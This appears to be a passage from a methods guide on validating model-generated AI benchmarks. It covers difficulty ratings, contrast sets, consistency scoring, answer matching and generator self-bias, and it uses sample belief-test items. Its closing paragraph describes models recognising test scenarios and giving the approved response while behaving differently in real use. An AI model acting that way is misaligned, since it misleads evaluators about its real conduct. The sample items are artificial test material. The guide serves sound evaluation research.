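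*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) gives a real example of this, although it compares an automatic score with a person's ratings rather than one test with another. Across six models, the rank correlation was 0.94. The score and the ratings agreed on 97.4% of comparisons between a leading model's answer and a small model's, but on only 59.8% of comparisons between two leading models, where guessing would give 50%.

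Builders should therefore report agreement separately for models of similar ability. They can also draw many random samples of stories from each set, with replacement, and count how often each pair of models keeps its order. In the invented example, the human-written scores have standard errors of over 2 points, so A may not really be better than B. The human-written items need the same scrutiny as G's, because faults in either set could cause a disagreement.

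### Asking a model how hard an item is

Asking one model to rate the items costs less than testing dozens of models, but the model can underestimate the items' difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested such ratings on 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each already labelled easy, medium or hard. On a held-out set of 217, GPT-5.4 called 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones easy. GPT-5 did not call any question hard.

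The older GPT-4.1 did better, identifying 85% of the medium questions and 43% of the hard ones. A small model trained on about 1,000 labelled questions had the best overall agreement with the labels. GPT-5's ratings got worse when it reasoned for longer and improved when it was asked to answer as a weak student. Wang and colleagues suggest that capable models have trouble predicting what students would find hard.

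The labels describe difficulty for students, though, and a question that is hard for a student may be easy for most current models. Builders of AI benchmarks would need a similar study that compares difficulty ratings with models' scores.

The ratings are also inconsistent. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated most of the real hard programming problems easy, then wrote 385 problems meant to be hard and rated 384 of them medium. Models can also overestimate difficulty. For *QuantumBench* (2025), GPT-5 rated physics questions as harder than human experts did, possibly because many contained long descriptions and equations.

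Predicting discrimination is harder still. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 42 models, each with four prompts, to predict the discrimination values of 793 Cambridge English reading questions. They compared the predictions with values from real students. Among questions for students at the same level, the median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.012, and the best was 0.172. Labelled examples taught three of the models the usual range of values but not which questions discriminated well.

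Calculating discrimination from the models' own answers worked somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.231. Nearly all of this correlation came from differences between models, and telling a model to act as a weaker or stronger student added little. The estimates could still help reviewers choose which questions to check. The 20% of questions with the lowest estimates included 41% of those that separated students poorly, about twice as many as a random 20% would.

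Models are the test-takers in an AI benchmark, so their answers measure the items' difficulty and discrimination directly, whereas in a test for students they are only a rough substitute for human answers. Trying the benchmark items on a varied group of models is therefore much more informative than asking one model to judge them.

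## Testing whether a high score reflects reasoning

Even when an item is valid, hard and good at separating models, a model may answer it without the skill the builders want to measure. One way to check is to change the item and see whether the answer changes only when it should. A model that works out what Ilse knows should give a different answer if the new version has her see her passport being moved, but the same answer if only the wording changes.

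### Contrast sets, paraphrases and consistency

A contrast set is an item together with small edits of it that change the key. A paraphrase is an edit that leaves the key the same. Under consistency scoring, a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. Here is one group from the belief benchmark, with the same question and options each time:

| Version | Story | Key |
|---|---|---|
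| Original | Ilse puts her passport in the desk drawer and goes to work. While she is out, her brother Tomas moves it to the kitchen shelf. He does not tell her. In the evening Ilse comes home and starts to pack. | In the desk drawer |
| Contrast | Ilse puts her passport in the desk drawer. Before she goes to work, she watches her brother Tomas move it to the kitchen shelf. In the evening Ilse comes home and starts to pack. | On the kitchen shelf |
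| Reworded | Tomas moved his sister Ilse's passport to the kitchen shelf while she was at work, and said nothing about it. She had left it in the desk drawer that morning. Now she is home and about to pack. | In the desk drawer |

Several simple shortcuts get at least one of the three right, but none of those below gets all of them:

| Way of answering | Original | Contrast | Reworded | Correct |
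|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what Ilse knows | Drawer | Shelf | Drawer | 3 |
| Give the passport's real location | Shelf | Shelf | Shelf | 1 |
| Give its first location | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | 2 |
| Give the first place named | Drawer | Drawer | Shelf | 1 |
| Give the last place named | Shelf | Shelf | Drawer | 2 |

The reworded version is useful here mainly because it names the shelf before the drawer. If it had kept the original order, a model could have answered both versions correctly by picking the first place named.

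A model that guesses independently among four options scores 25% on single items but has only a (1/4)³, or about 1.6%, chance of passing a group of three. If it rules out the coat and the car and guesses between the other two options, it passes 12.5% of groups. If it also gives the original and reworded stories the same answer, it passes 25%.

The group score also shows whether a model's mistakes fall on the same stories. Suppose a model answers 90% of each version correctly. It passes 90% of the groups if it fails all three versions of the same stories, but only 70% if it never fails more than one version of a story. Builders should also publish the score for each version, because a model that fails only the contrast stories has a different problem from one that fails only the reworded ones.

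### Seven ways to change a HellaSwag question

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces seven variants of each of 1,600 HellaSwag-style questions, in English and Chinese. In one original question, a woman walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs it. The correct ending is that she stands and lifts it over her head.

| Variant | Change to the question | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | Rewords the opening and the correct ending | Paraphrase |
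| Reverse conversion | Gives the ending and asks what came before | New question, same facts |
| Causal inference | Asks why she lifts the weight | New question, same facts |
| Sentence ordering | Asks for the right order of shuffled sentences | New question, same facts |
| Scenario refinement | She decides not to lift, so another ending becomes correct | Contrast |
| Negative transformation | Asks what she will not do | Contrast |
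| Critical testing | She postpones her workout, so "none of the above" becomes correct | Contrast |

The language model Qwen-Max drafted the variants. Some did not fit the definition of their type, and others had more than one correct option or an opening that made no sense. Human annotators checked every draft, and the team kept 11,200 of the 24,260 (46%).

The study tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the averages over both languages for people and some of the stronger models:

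| Test-taker | Originals | Variants | Original and variant both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen-Max | 90.6% | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2% | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 51.3% | 37.4% |

The last column is less strict than consistency over a whole group. The study's formula counts pairs of an original question and one of its variants, so a guesser would score about 6%, but the study gives the chance level as 0.0015%, which is the probability of guessing all eight questions correctly. The human figure also looks wrong, since the other two human scores imply at least 92.9% if they come from the same questions.

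The published averages imply that GPT-4o answered 77% of variants correctly when it had answered the original question correctly, and 68% when it had not. This difference is small, so the form of the question probably mattered more than the particular piece of knowledge. Li and colleagues instead conclude that the models lack a true understanding of the commonsense knowledge behind the questions. If that were the main cause, a model that missed an original should usually miss its variants too.

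Models did well on the restatement, causal inference and sentence ordering variants. For almost all models, scenario refinement and negative transformation together accounted for more than half of the drop in performance. One would expect this pattern if models treated the situation as a familiar one and failed to account for the edit that changed it.

Faults in the variants could produce the same pattern. In the published example of scenario refinement, a woman changes her mind about lifting a barbell, and the answer marked correct is that she instead "swings and lands in her arms". A careful reader would probably choose "pulls the barbell forward". The negative example marks the same answer correct after "The lady will not", where it is ungrammatical, although two of the wrong options are grammatical there. Two examples can't show how common such faults are. People's high average score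 is some reassurance, but it could hide one weak type of variant, since people could score 80% on one type and nearly 100% on the other six.

The scoring method may also explain part of the result. Average accuracy on the negative variants was 9.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. For the open models, which made up most of the 41, software calculated how probable each ending was as a continuation of the text and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. A model could be capable of identifying as true the statement that the woman will not land in her own arms, and still assign it a low probability because people are unlikely to write it.

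When the open models saw three worked examples and reasoned in English before answering, their average score across all the variants rose from about 45% to 65%. Reasoning without the examples lowered it to 38%. A benchmark builder should therefore try more than one prompting method before attributing a drop in score to poor reasoning.

### Humanity's First Exam

Current models do much better on simple questions, but they still don't always answer them correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some about images. The questions form 136 families of four, and the main score counts a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

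The Google researchers first collected social media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models. They used these and other sources to build a trial set of 500 questions, from which they identified 23 skills. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to test only one skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the seed was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would seem absurd. 321 seeds met these conditions, and the published test covers 20 of the 23 skills.

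Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that each family of questions has a seed and three variants that change the seed's wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. Four people answered the seeds independently, and every seed in the final set had at least three correct answers. This is good evidence that the seeds' answer keys are right, but the check does not cover the other 408 questions.

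The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter score, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

The scores also show roughly how the mistakes were distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%, so most of its mistakes must have come from about ten families, in which it got nearly five of every 16 answers wrong.

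Wrong answer keys probably explain little of this, because the five best models all solved every family when one success in four attempts counted as solving it. A strong model would rarely match a wrong key even once. Ambiguous questions are a more plausible cause, since a model might alternate between two defensible answers. Outsiders can only partly check this, because 432 of the 544 questions are private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

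The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the seeds, below the best models' 96% to 98% on the whole set. If people made mistakes at random, someone with that accuracy would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time. A fair comparison would require people to answer whole families of questions.

The overall score also measures reasoning less than it might seem to. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. Like any score on a filtered set, 85.8% is a poor guide to how reliably the best models answer easy questions in general.

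Builders can still use the scoring method. Faisal reports that the models attempted each question six times, which is more than the four attempts that the score requires. Suppose c of the six attempts are correct. The chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is then:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c, and C(6, 4) is 15. Six correct attempts give a score of 1, five give 1/3 and four give 1/15, so one wrong attempt in six removes two thirds of the credit for that question. Builders should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole families, as the Google team did.

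### Letting the model answer in its own words

All the versions in the belief group still show the model four options, which may contain clues. Answer matching removes the options. The model gets only the story and the question, and writes its own answer. A second model, the matcher, then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the correct one in the key. This is easier than judging an answer without a key, because the matcher does not have to solve the problem itself.

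Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods on the hardest level of MATH, the set of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 7B answered the questions, and a program that applies fixed rules decided which free answers were correct. They measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's pi, a chance-corrected coefficient similar to kappa:

| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
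|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the answer without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the answer with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 compares the answer with the key | 0.98 |

Questions on which the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer itself accounted for 85% of the disagreement with multiple choice. A very small model with the answer key graded answers better than a very large one without it.

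The program could not check answers to MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so people graded those. Answer matching with recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as two people agreed with each other, while multiple choice and judging without an answer key both agreed poorly with them. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed the ranking of several models. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, so cost is not a good reason to keep using multiple choice.

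Even a good matcher will mark a correct answer wrong if the key is wrong. If the story has Ilse make tea beside the open shelf and the key is still the drawer, a model that writes "on the kitchen shelf" loses the point.

The question must also have one answer that a reader can find without the options. "Which of these is a renewable resource?" can't be answered without them, and the researchers had to filter out such questions before the human grading. Builders can rewrite some of them or list several acceptable answers. For other tasks, a direct check is better. For example, a task to draw a network that contains a loop has endless correct answers, and looking for a loop is easier than comparing each drawing with a reference.

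The belief benchmark suits answer matching well because each question has one short answer. The builders need to decide before testing which answers count as matches. "In her desk" should match the drawer, but "at home" should not, because it is true of both places. Answer matching does not remove clues in the story, however. A model that always writes the last place named will still be right on every reworded item built like the one above.

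### Why a group can fail for other reasons

A model may fail a group only because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. If it is right 95% of the time on each version and its errors are independent, it will pass about 86% of three-item groups. A steady total score does not rule this out. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports that total scores moved by only 0.2 to 1.6 points over five runs, but gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

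Repeating each item shows how much a model's answers to it vary. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) took 50 answers per item from Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks and split them into two halves. Items with a higher share of correct answers in one half tended to have a higher share in the other, with rank correlations of about 0.85 or more. At least for that small model, some items were reliably harder than others, and repeated attempts could identify them.

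The belief benchmark's builders could therefore test a model ten times on each version. Nine correct answers on every version would suggest occasional errors. Ten correct answers on both the original and the contrast story but three on the reworded one would suggest that the wording affects the model's answers.

People's answers vary too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people a second try at everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong, such as where Chicago is relative to someone who was facing it and then turned right. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, more so for some types of question than others. A human baseline for consistency should therefore include repeated answers to the same questions, preferably collected some days apart so that people don't just remember what they chose.

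Flawed variants lower consistency more than ordinary scores. At the earlier flaw rate of 7.3%, about 20% of three-item groups would contain at least one flawed item if the flaws were independent. If all the flaws were wrong keys, a perfect test-taker would score about 93% on single items but only 80% on groups. Each variant therefore needs the full human check.

### What a passed group leaves open

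Agreement across paraphrases is weak evidence of reasoning on its own. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, reports that people's answers agreed across rewordings of a question about 85% of the time, while those of eight of the nine models agreed 100% of the time. The ninth, Scout, repeated its answers to identical questions about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on about 21% of opposed personality items. These questions are about attitudes and have no right answer, but answers to a belief item could also be consistent without reasoning. A program that always answers "in the desk drawer" would give the same answer to every paraphrase, and would give it even if a change in what Ilse saw made it wrong.

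Contrast sets are harder to pass by accident, but the generator's habits can still make them easy. Suppose G writes "watches" in every story where the character sees the move, and never in the others. A program could pass all three versions above without tracking anyone's beliefs by answering "shelf" when it finds that word and "drawer" when it does not. Testing the program on thousands of such groups would not reveal this, because G would have written the same clue into all of them.

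The builders can add a story of the original type in which Ilse watches Tomas make coffee and leaves before he moves the passport. They can also have people write some of the variants, or have a program generate them from a record of who saw what, and compare the model's scores on these with its scores on G's variants. A large gap would suggest that the model relies on patterns in G's writing, provided the new variants are as difficult and valid as G's.

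A model could also pass those by using the rule that anyone who was out when an object moved still believes it is in the old place. This rule is close to the skill, but it fails if Tomas phones Ilse at work to tell her about the shelf. If the model also answers correctly in that case, the builders have ruled out one more shortcut, but they still have not observed how the model reached its answers.

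## Measuring whether the generator has an advantage on its own test

If G comes first on the belief benchmark, it may be the best model at reasoning about beliefs, or it may have benefited from writing the stories and answer keys. Its score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the builders also need to compare G with the same other models on a test it didn't write.

### Calculating self-bias

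Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, turn this comparison into a number. They divide a model's score by the average score of a panel of reference models, because some tests are harder than others. They do so for the model's own test and for a human-written test of the same skill, then subtract:

self-bias = (model's score / panel average, own test) − (model's score / panel average, human-written test)

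Suppose G scores 80% on the belief benchmark, where the panel averages 64%, and 69% on a human-written version, where the panel averages 60%. The ratios of G's score to the panel's average are 1.25 and 1.15, so G's self-bias is the difference, 0.10. If G had the same relative lead on its own test as on the human-written one, it would have scored 73.6%, so its advantage is about 6 points.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each write a mathematics test and a language-understanding test. They used MATH and MMLU-Pro as the human-written versions. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

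The figures for single models are less reliable than the averages. Some models did relatively worse on most of the generated tests, whichever model wrote them, and a statistical check suggested that these models had seen the human-written questions in training. That would raise their ratios on the human-written test and hide any self-bias. The averages don't have this problem because the seven models also served as the panel, so their ratios on the human-written test must average exactly 1, whatever they had memorised.

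Dividing by the panel average only partly corrects for difficulty. On an easy test all the scores move towards 100%, so all the ratios move towards 1. The table applies the formula to the invented scores of models A to F from the earlier comparison of human-written and generated belief items:

| Model | Ratio, human-written items | Ratio, generated items | Difference | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
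| A | 1.29 | 1.08 | −0.21 | 1.66 |
| B | 1.24 | 1.09 | −0.15 | 2.15 |
| C | 1.20 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 2.74 |
| D | 0.96 | 1.02 | +0.05 | 1.75 |
| E | 0.76 | 0.91 | +0.16 | 1.53 |
| F | 0.55 | 0.79 | +0.24 | 1.47 |

If F had written the generated items, the formula would give it a self-bias of 0.24, even though F gained mainly because the items were easy. The same problem could inflate an average over several generators. If strong models write hard tests and weak models write easy ones, each will have a higher ratio on its own test, and the average self-bias will be positive even if authorship gives no advantage.

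Log-odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, are a better measure when items differ in difficulty. By that measure, A and F gained about the same amount, and C gained noticeably more. If C's log-odds had risen only by the other models' average, it would have scored about 95% on the generated items instead of 98%. If C is G or a close relative, the builders should look for the reason for its larger gain.

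### Wrong keys, topics and style

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the source of the advantage by changing one part of a test at a time:

| Source of advantage | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Human-written questions with the model's answers as keys | 0.0921 (67%) | 0.0545 (80%) |
| Choice of topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by someone else | 0.0247 (18%) | 0.0077 (11%) |
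| Language style | Human-written questions reworded by the model, with the original keys | 0.0205 (15%) | 0.0061 (9%) |
| Sum of the three | | 0.1373 | 0.0683 |
| Self-bias measured directly | | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. That sum is larger than the measured self-bias, by a third in mathematics and by a fifth in language understanding, so the parts overlap or include some error. One possible reason is that the models made more mistakes on the human-written questions than on their own, which would exaggerate the effect of wrong answer keys.

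Another weakness of the topic figures is that OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the models' questions. People should have done this, but it was impractical for so many tests. Any mistakes or habits that o3-mini shares with the generators, two of which are also OpenAI models, would affect the result.

The large share for wrong keys makes sense, because a model that makes a mistake while writing a key will often repeat it while taking the test. Yuan and colleagues prove that models agree with their own keys, on average, at least as often as with keys from the whole group. Suppose that on one ambiguous story G answers "shelf" 80% of the time and "drawer" 20%, while model H does the reverse. G will match its own key 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and H will match G's key 32% of the time. These percentages are the same whether or not the key is right.

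Even a few wrong keys can give the generator an advantage. Suppose 73 wrong keys remain in the belief benchmark, as in the earlier calculation, and G repeats its mistake on 80% of them while its rivals choose the same wrong option on 20%. G then gains about 44 items, or 4.4 points, over its rivals.

Having people correct the answer keys should remove the largest part of the advantage but leave the effects of topic and style. This is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues did not test benchmarks that people had checked. In their mathematics tests, the topic and style effects add up to about 0.045, or roughly 3 points if the panel averages 64%. In language understanding, they are worth less than 1 point.

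This assumes that the annotators catch G's wrong keys. If they saw G's key before answering, they may have approved some of its mistakes. The builders can test for this by scoring every model again with the annotators' blind majority answers as the keys. If G's score drops more than the other models' scores, its own keys were probably helping it. The quotas in the specification limit how far G can choose topics that avoid situations it handles badly.

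### When the generator also grades the answers

Some tests have no answer key. In a translation test, for example, the model that writes the text often grades the translations too. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote a text graded its translations from 1 to 6. The table shows the average ranks for translation into English from four languages, including Bemba, spoken in Zambia, and Aymara, spoken in the Andes. A lower rank is better.

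| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others, at least as they graded it.

Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. For Claude this is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55. A negative number means that a model favours itself, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' formula a positive number does. The measure treats the average rank on the other two tests as correct, so it can't distinguish a model that overrates itself from one that the other two underrate.

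To separate the effects of writing and grading, the researchers gave each model only one job at a time. When a model wrote the texts, an independent automatic metric, MetricX-QE, graded the translations. When it graded, the texts came from FLORES-200, a human-written collection.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grading only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
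| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing a test and from grading it compound. All three models favoured themselves more when they did both than when they only wrote the test, but only Claude favoured itself more than when it only graded. The grading-only experiment used different texts, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, grading looks like the larger problem, and a benchmark builder can avoid it by not using any of the tested models as graders.

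The advantage a model gets from writing the test texts seems to come partly from their lack of variety. Each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. In Bemba and Aymara, Gemini got stuck repeating a phrase in 22.3% of its texts, GPT in 5.8% and Claude in none. When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, Gemini was somewhat less likely to keep the repetition. It did so in 81% of its translations, compared with 87% for GPT and 95% for Claude.

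Choosing more varied texts helped a little. The researchers compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with a random 50, using only the independent metric. Self-bias shrank from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT, and went from −0.05 to +0.05 for Claude. When the models also graded, Claude's self-bias was still −0.60 on the most varied texts.

The bias was also much stronger in languages that the models handled less well. When the source text was in Bemba, the bias was −0.59 for Gemini, −0.20 for GPT and −0.62 for Claude. When the source text was in English and the target language was Bemba or Aymara, it stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that all three models write varied English but reuse a few patterns in rarer languages.

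Their test with chatbot prompts supports this only in part. Gemini's self-bias grew from −0.02 in English to −0.39 in Bemba, but GPT's hardly changed (−0.21 and −0.22). Common languages can also hide a bias. In translations from Chinese to English, every model's average grade was above 5.5 out of 6, so no model could gain much.

Yuan and colleagues found that style was the smallest part of self-bias, but Xu and colleagues treat it as a main cause. The difference probably comes from the tasks. On a test with an answer key, a model that understands an unfamiliar wording can still get full credit. In translation, the model has to work on the wording itself, and the grader judges the wording of the result. The belief benchmark is closer to a test with an answer key because its answers are short and in English. It would become more like translation if its builders asked for long explanations and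 had G grade them.

### Models from the same developer

A model may also have an advantage on a test that another model from the same developer wrote, since the two often share training data. Zheng and colleagues compared each model family's accuracy on items written by a model in that family with its accuracy on items written by models outside it. They call the differences "typically modest". In their English computer science test, the differences ranged from +2.6 points for GPT models to −9.1 for Claude.

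They also warn that such a gap may only mean that a family writes easier or harder items than the others. Their published averages allow a rough correction for this. The third column below shows how much better or worse the whole panel did on each family's items than on the rest, and the last column subtracts that difference from the family's own gap.

| Family | Own items minus others' | Same gap for the whole panel | Remainder |
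|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

After the correction, seven of the eight families are within about a point of zero. Qwen's apparent disadvantage becomes a slight advantage, because its items were hard for everyone. Claude's remains, but it is based on one model's answers to 243 items. The correction is approximate, since the panel's averages leave out answers that a model had to grade.

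*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tool-use tasks written by models from several families. The average advantage on tasks from a model's own family was only 0.5 points, but this average hides large exceptions. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, and GPT-5.4 mini did 28.2 points better on its own family's tasks. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 20 points worse on theirs.

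The percentages imply that the last three models had only 25 to 46 own-family tasks each, so chance may account for some of their gaps. GLM-5.1 had about 114, so chance is unlikely to explain its gap. Its family may have written easier tasks. Checking this would require the other 23 models' scores on those tasks.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports a same-family advantage close to zero for four model families on tests of spotting anomalies in text, and no family scored highest on the test it had generated. The second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can gain several points from writing a test and still score below a better model.

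### Whether models recognise their own text

A model could favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Most recent evidence suggests models are bad at recognising their own text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a passage. The models were right about 10% of the time, which is chance level. For the longer passages, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written 40% of the texts.

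Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found much the same for computer code. When models were shown one program and asked whether they had written it, their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, after adjusting for how readily they said yes. When asked to choose between two programs, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own 84% of the time if the other was DeepSeek-V3's, but only 32% if it was GPT-5's. The models mostly claimed the longer, better-documented program, whichever model had written it.

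However, code does carry traces of its author. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and standardised names and layout, a trained classifier could still tell most pairs of authors apart, but the models' own guesses about authorship fell to about chance in ten of twelve repeated tests. A benchmark can therefore contain a generator's style even if the generator can't identify it.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own text. Accuracy depends heavily on the subject and on whether the model sees one text or two. Models also tend to identify the text they consider better as their own, so a strong model compared with a weak one will seem to recognise its own text. Some models still did better than chance when compared with models of similar strength, though few such comparisons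 were available. When the researchers trained three small models to recognise their own text, the models also preferred it more often, by a median of 25 percentage points when choosing between two texts.

That result matters most when a test-taker is also the grader. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly, and that GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models in their families. Llama and Mistral graders did not favour their own families. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most graders gave related models too much credit, even when checking answers against a list of specific criteria. On a health test, however, two Llama graders were harsher on related models.

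After removing differences in quality and difficulty, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference in any of the three families it tested. The safest course is still to assume a grader may be biased and check it against human grades.

None of this settles whether G has an advantage when it only answers questions. A model can repeat a mistake it made in the answer key, or find the wording easy to follow, without recognising the story as its own.

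### Remedies and their measured effects

Yuan and colleagues tried several remedies on generated tests of mathematics, language understanding and common sense. The starting values differ slightly from those above because this experiment used a larger, changing panel.

| Remedy | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Pooled topics | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
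| Rewording by other models | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Pooled keys | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, with several generators' tests mixed | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| The same, with weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

To pool topics, each generator saw all the others' topic lists and merged the best parts into its own. To pool keys, each generator read the other models' answers and reasoning, then decided whether to change its key. Pooling keys raised the share of correct keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. People who answer blind may well do better. If so, correcting keys can achieve more than the table shows.

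Rewording had a modest effect on mathematics questions and none on common-sense questions. Barkhordar and Thapa also cite earlier work in which paraphrased text took on the style of the paraphraser, so a model that rewords the belief stories could gain an advantage on them. The builders should use a model they don't plan to rank for the rewording, and have people check the answer keys again afterwards.

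Mixing the generators' tests reduced self-bias far more than the other remedies did, mostly through dilution. A model that wrote one seventh of the items can have an author's advantage on only that seventh. Self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven, while dividing 0.100 by the number of generators would give 0.033 and 0.014. Mixing spreads the advantage among the generators without removing it, so a model that wrote none of the items is still at a slight disadvantage to all of them.

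The method in the last row of the table gives some generators' tests more weight than others. It starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the combined test. It then gives more weight to each test whose scores correlate strongly with the combined scores, and repeats until the weights stop changing. This works only with enough generators. With seven, the correlation between the weights and the true self-bias was 0.95, but with three it was 0.45 and weighting hardly changed the result. A test that disagrees with the rest because it is better would also lose weight.

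Across all the settings, the full set of remedies raised the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833, but used about 30% more computation. Some of the models had apparently seen the human-written tests in training, so even a perfect correlation would not prove that the scores were right.

The simplest remedy is to leave the generator's family out of the ranking. That works if the family is of little interest, but a ranking without the leading developer's models may not be very useful. If models from several families wrote the items, the builders can instead score each model only on the items that other families wrote. When Kamiński and colleagues did this, the order of the 24 models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.997), but GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third.

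Under that method, each family takes a slightly different test. If GLM's tasks were easy for everyone, removing them only from GLM-5.1's test makes its new score too low. It is fairer to compare any two models only on the items that neither model's family wrote.

G wrote the entire belief benchmark, so there are no items from other models to mix with G's or to keep if G's are removed. The benchmark's builders could publish scores for G's model family separately, or have two or three other models write part of the next version.

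### If all models write alike

These remedies assume that generators differ. If they have all learned a similar style, neither mixing their tests nor having one reword another's items will remove it. St. Amand and colleagues mention a shared style as one possible explanation for why models have trouble telling each other's text apart. The earlier finding that generators share some telltale words with each other, and even with crowdworkers, also suggests a shared style.

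Self-bias compares models with one another, so it would not reveal an advantage that they all share. If every model scored 10% higher on generated stories than on equally hard human-written ones, the panel average would rise by the same proportion and every ratio would stay the same. Shared mistakes would also go undetected, because when all the models give the same wrong answer, pooling their answer keys confirms it. The ranking could still be correct, but the scores would be too high, and any comparison with people would be unfair.

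People can help detect a shared advantage by taking both versions of the test. Suppose people score 94% on the human-written belief items and 95% on the generated ones, while the models' average rises from 76% to 90%. The generated items are then much easier for models but hardly easier for people. The cause could be style, the choice of situations or some other clue that people don't use. The human writers need to work without a chatbot, because otherwise the two versions may share a style.

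## Checking whether models recognise generated scenarios as tests

A model that recognises the passport story as a test question still has to work out what Ilse knows. Recognition matters more when a benchmark measures behaviour, such as honesty with users or refusal of harmful requests. Most models can tell which response the benchmark's builders would approve of, so a model that recognises a scenario as a test may give that response and behave differently in real use.

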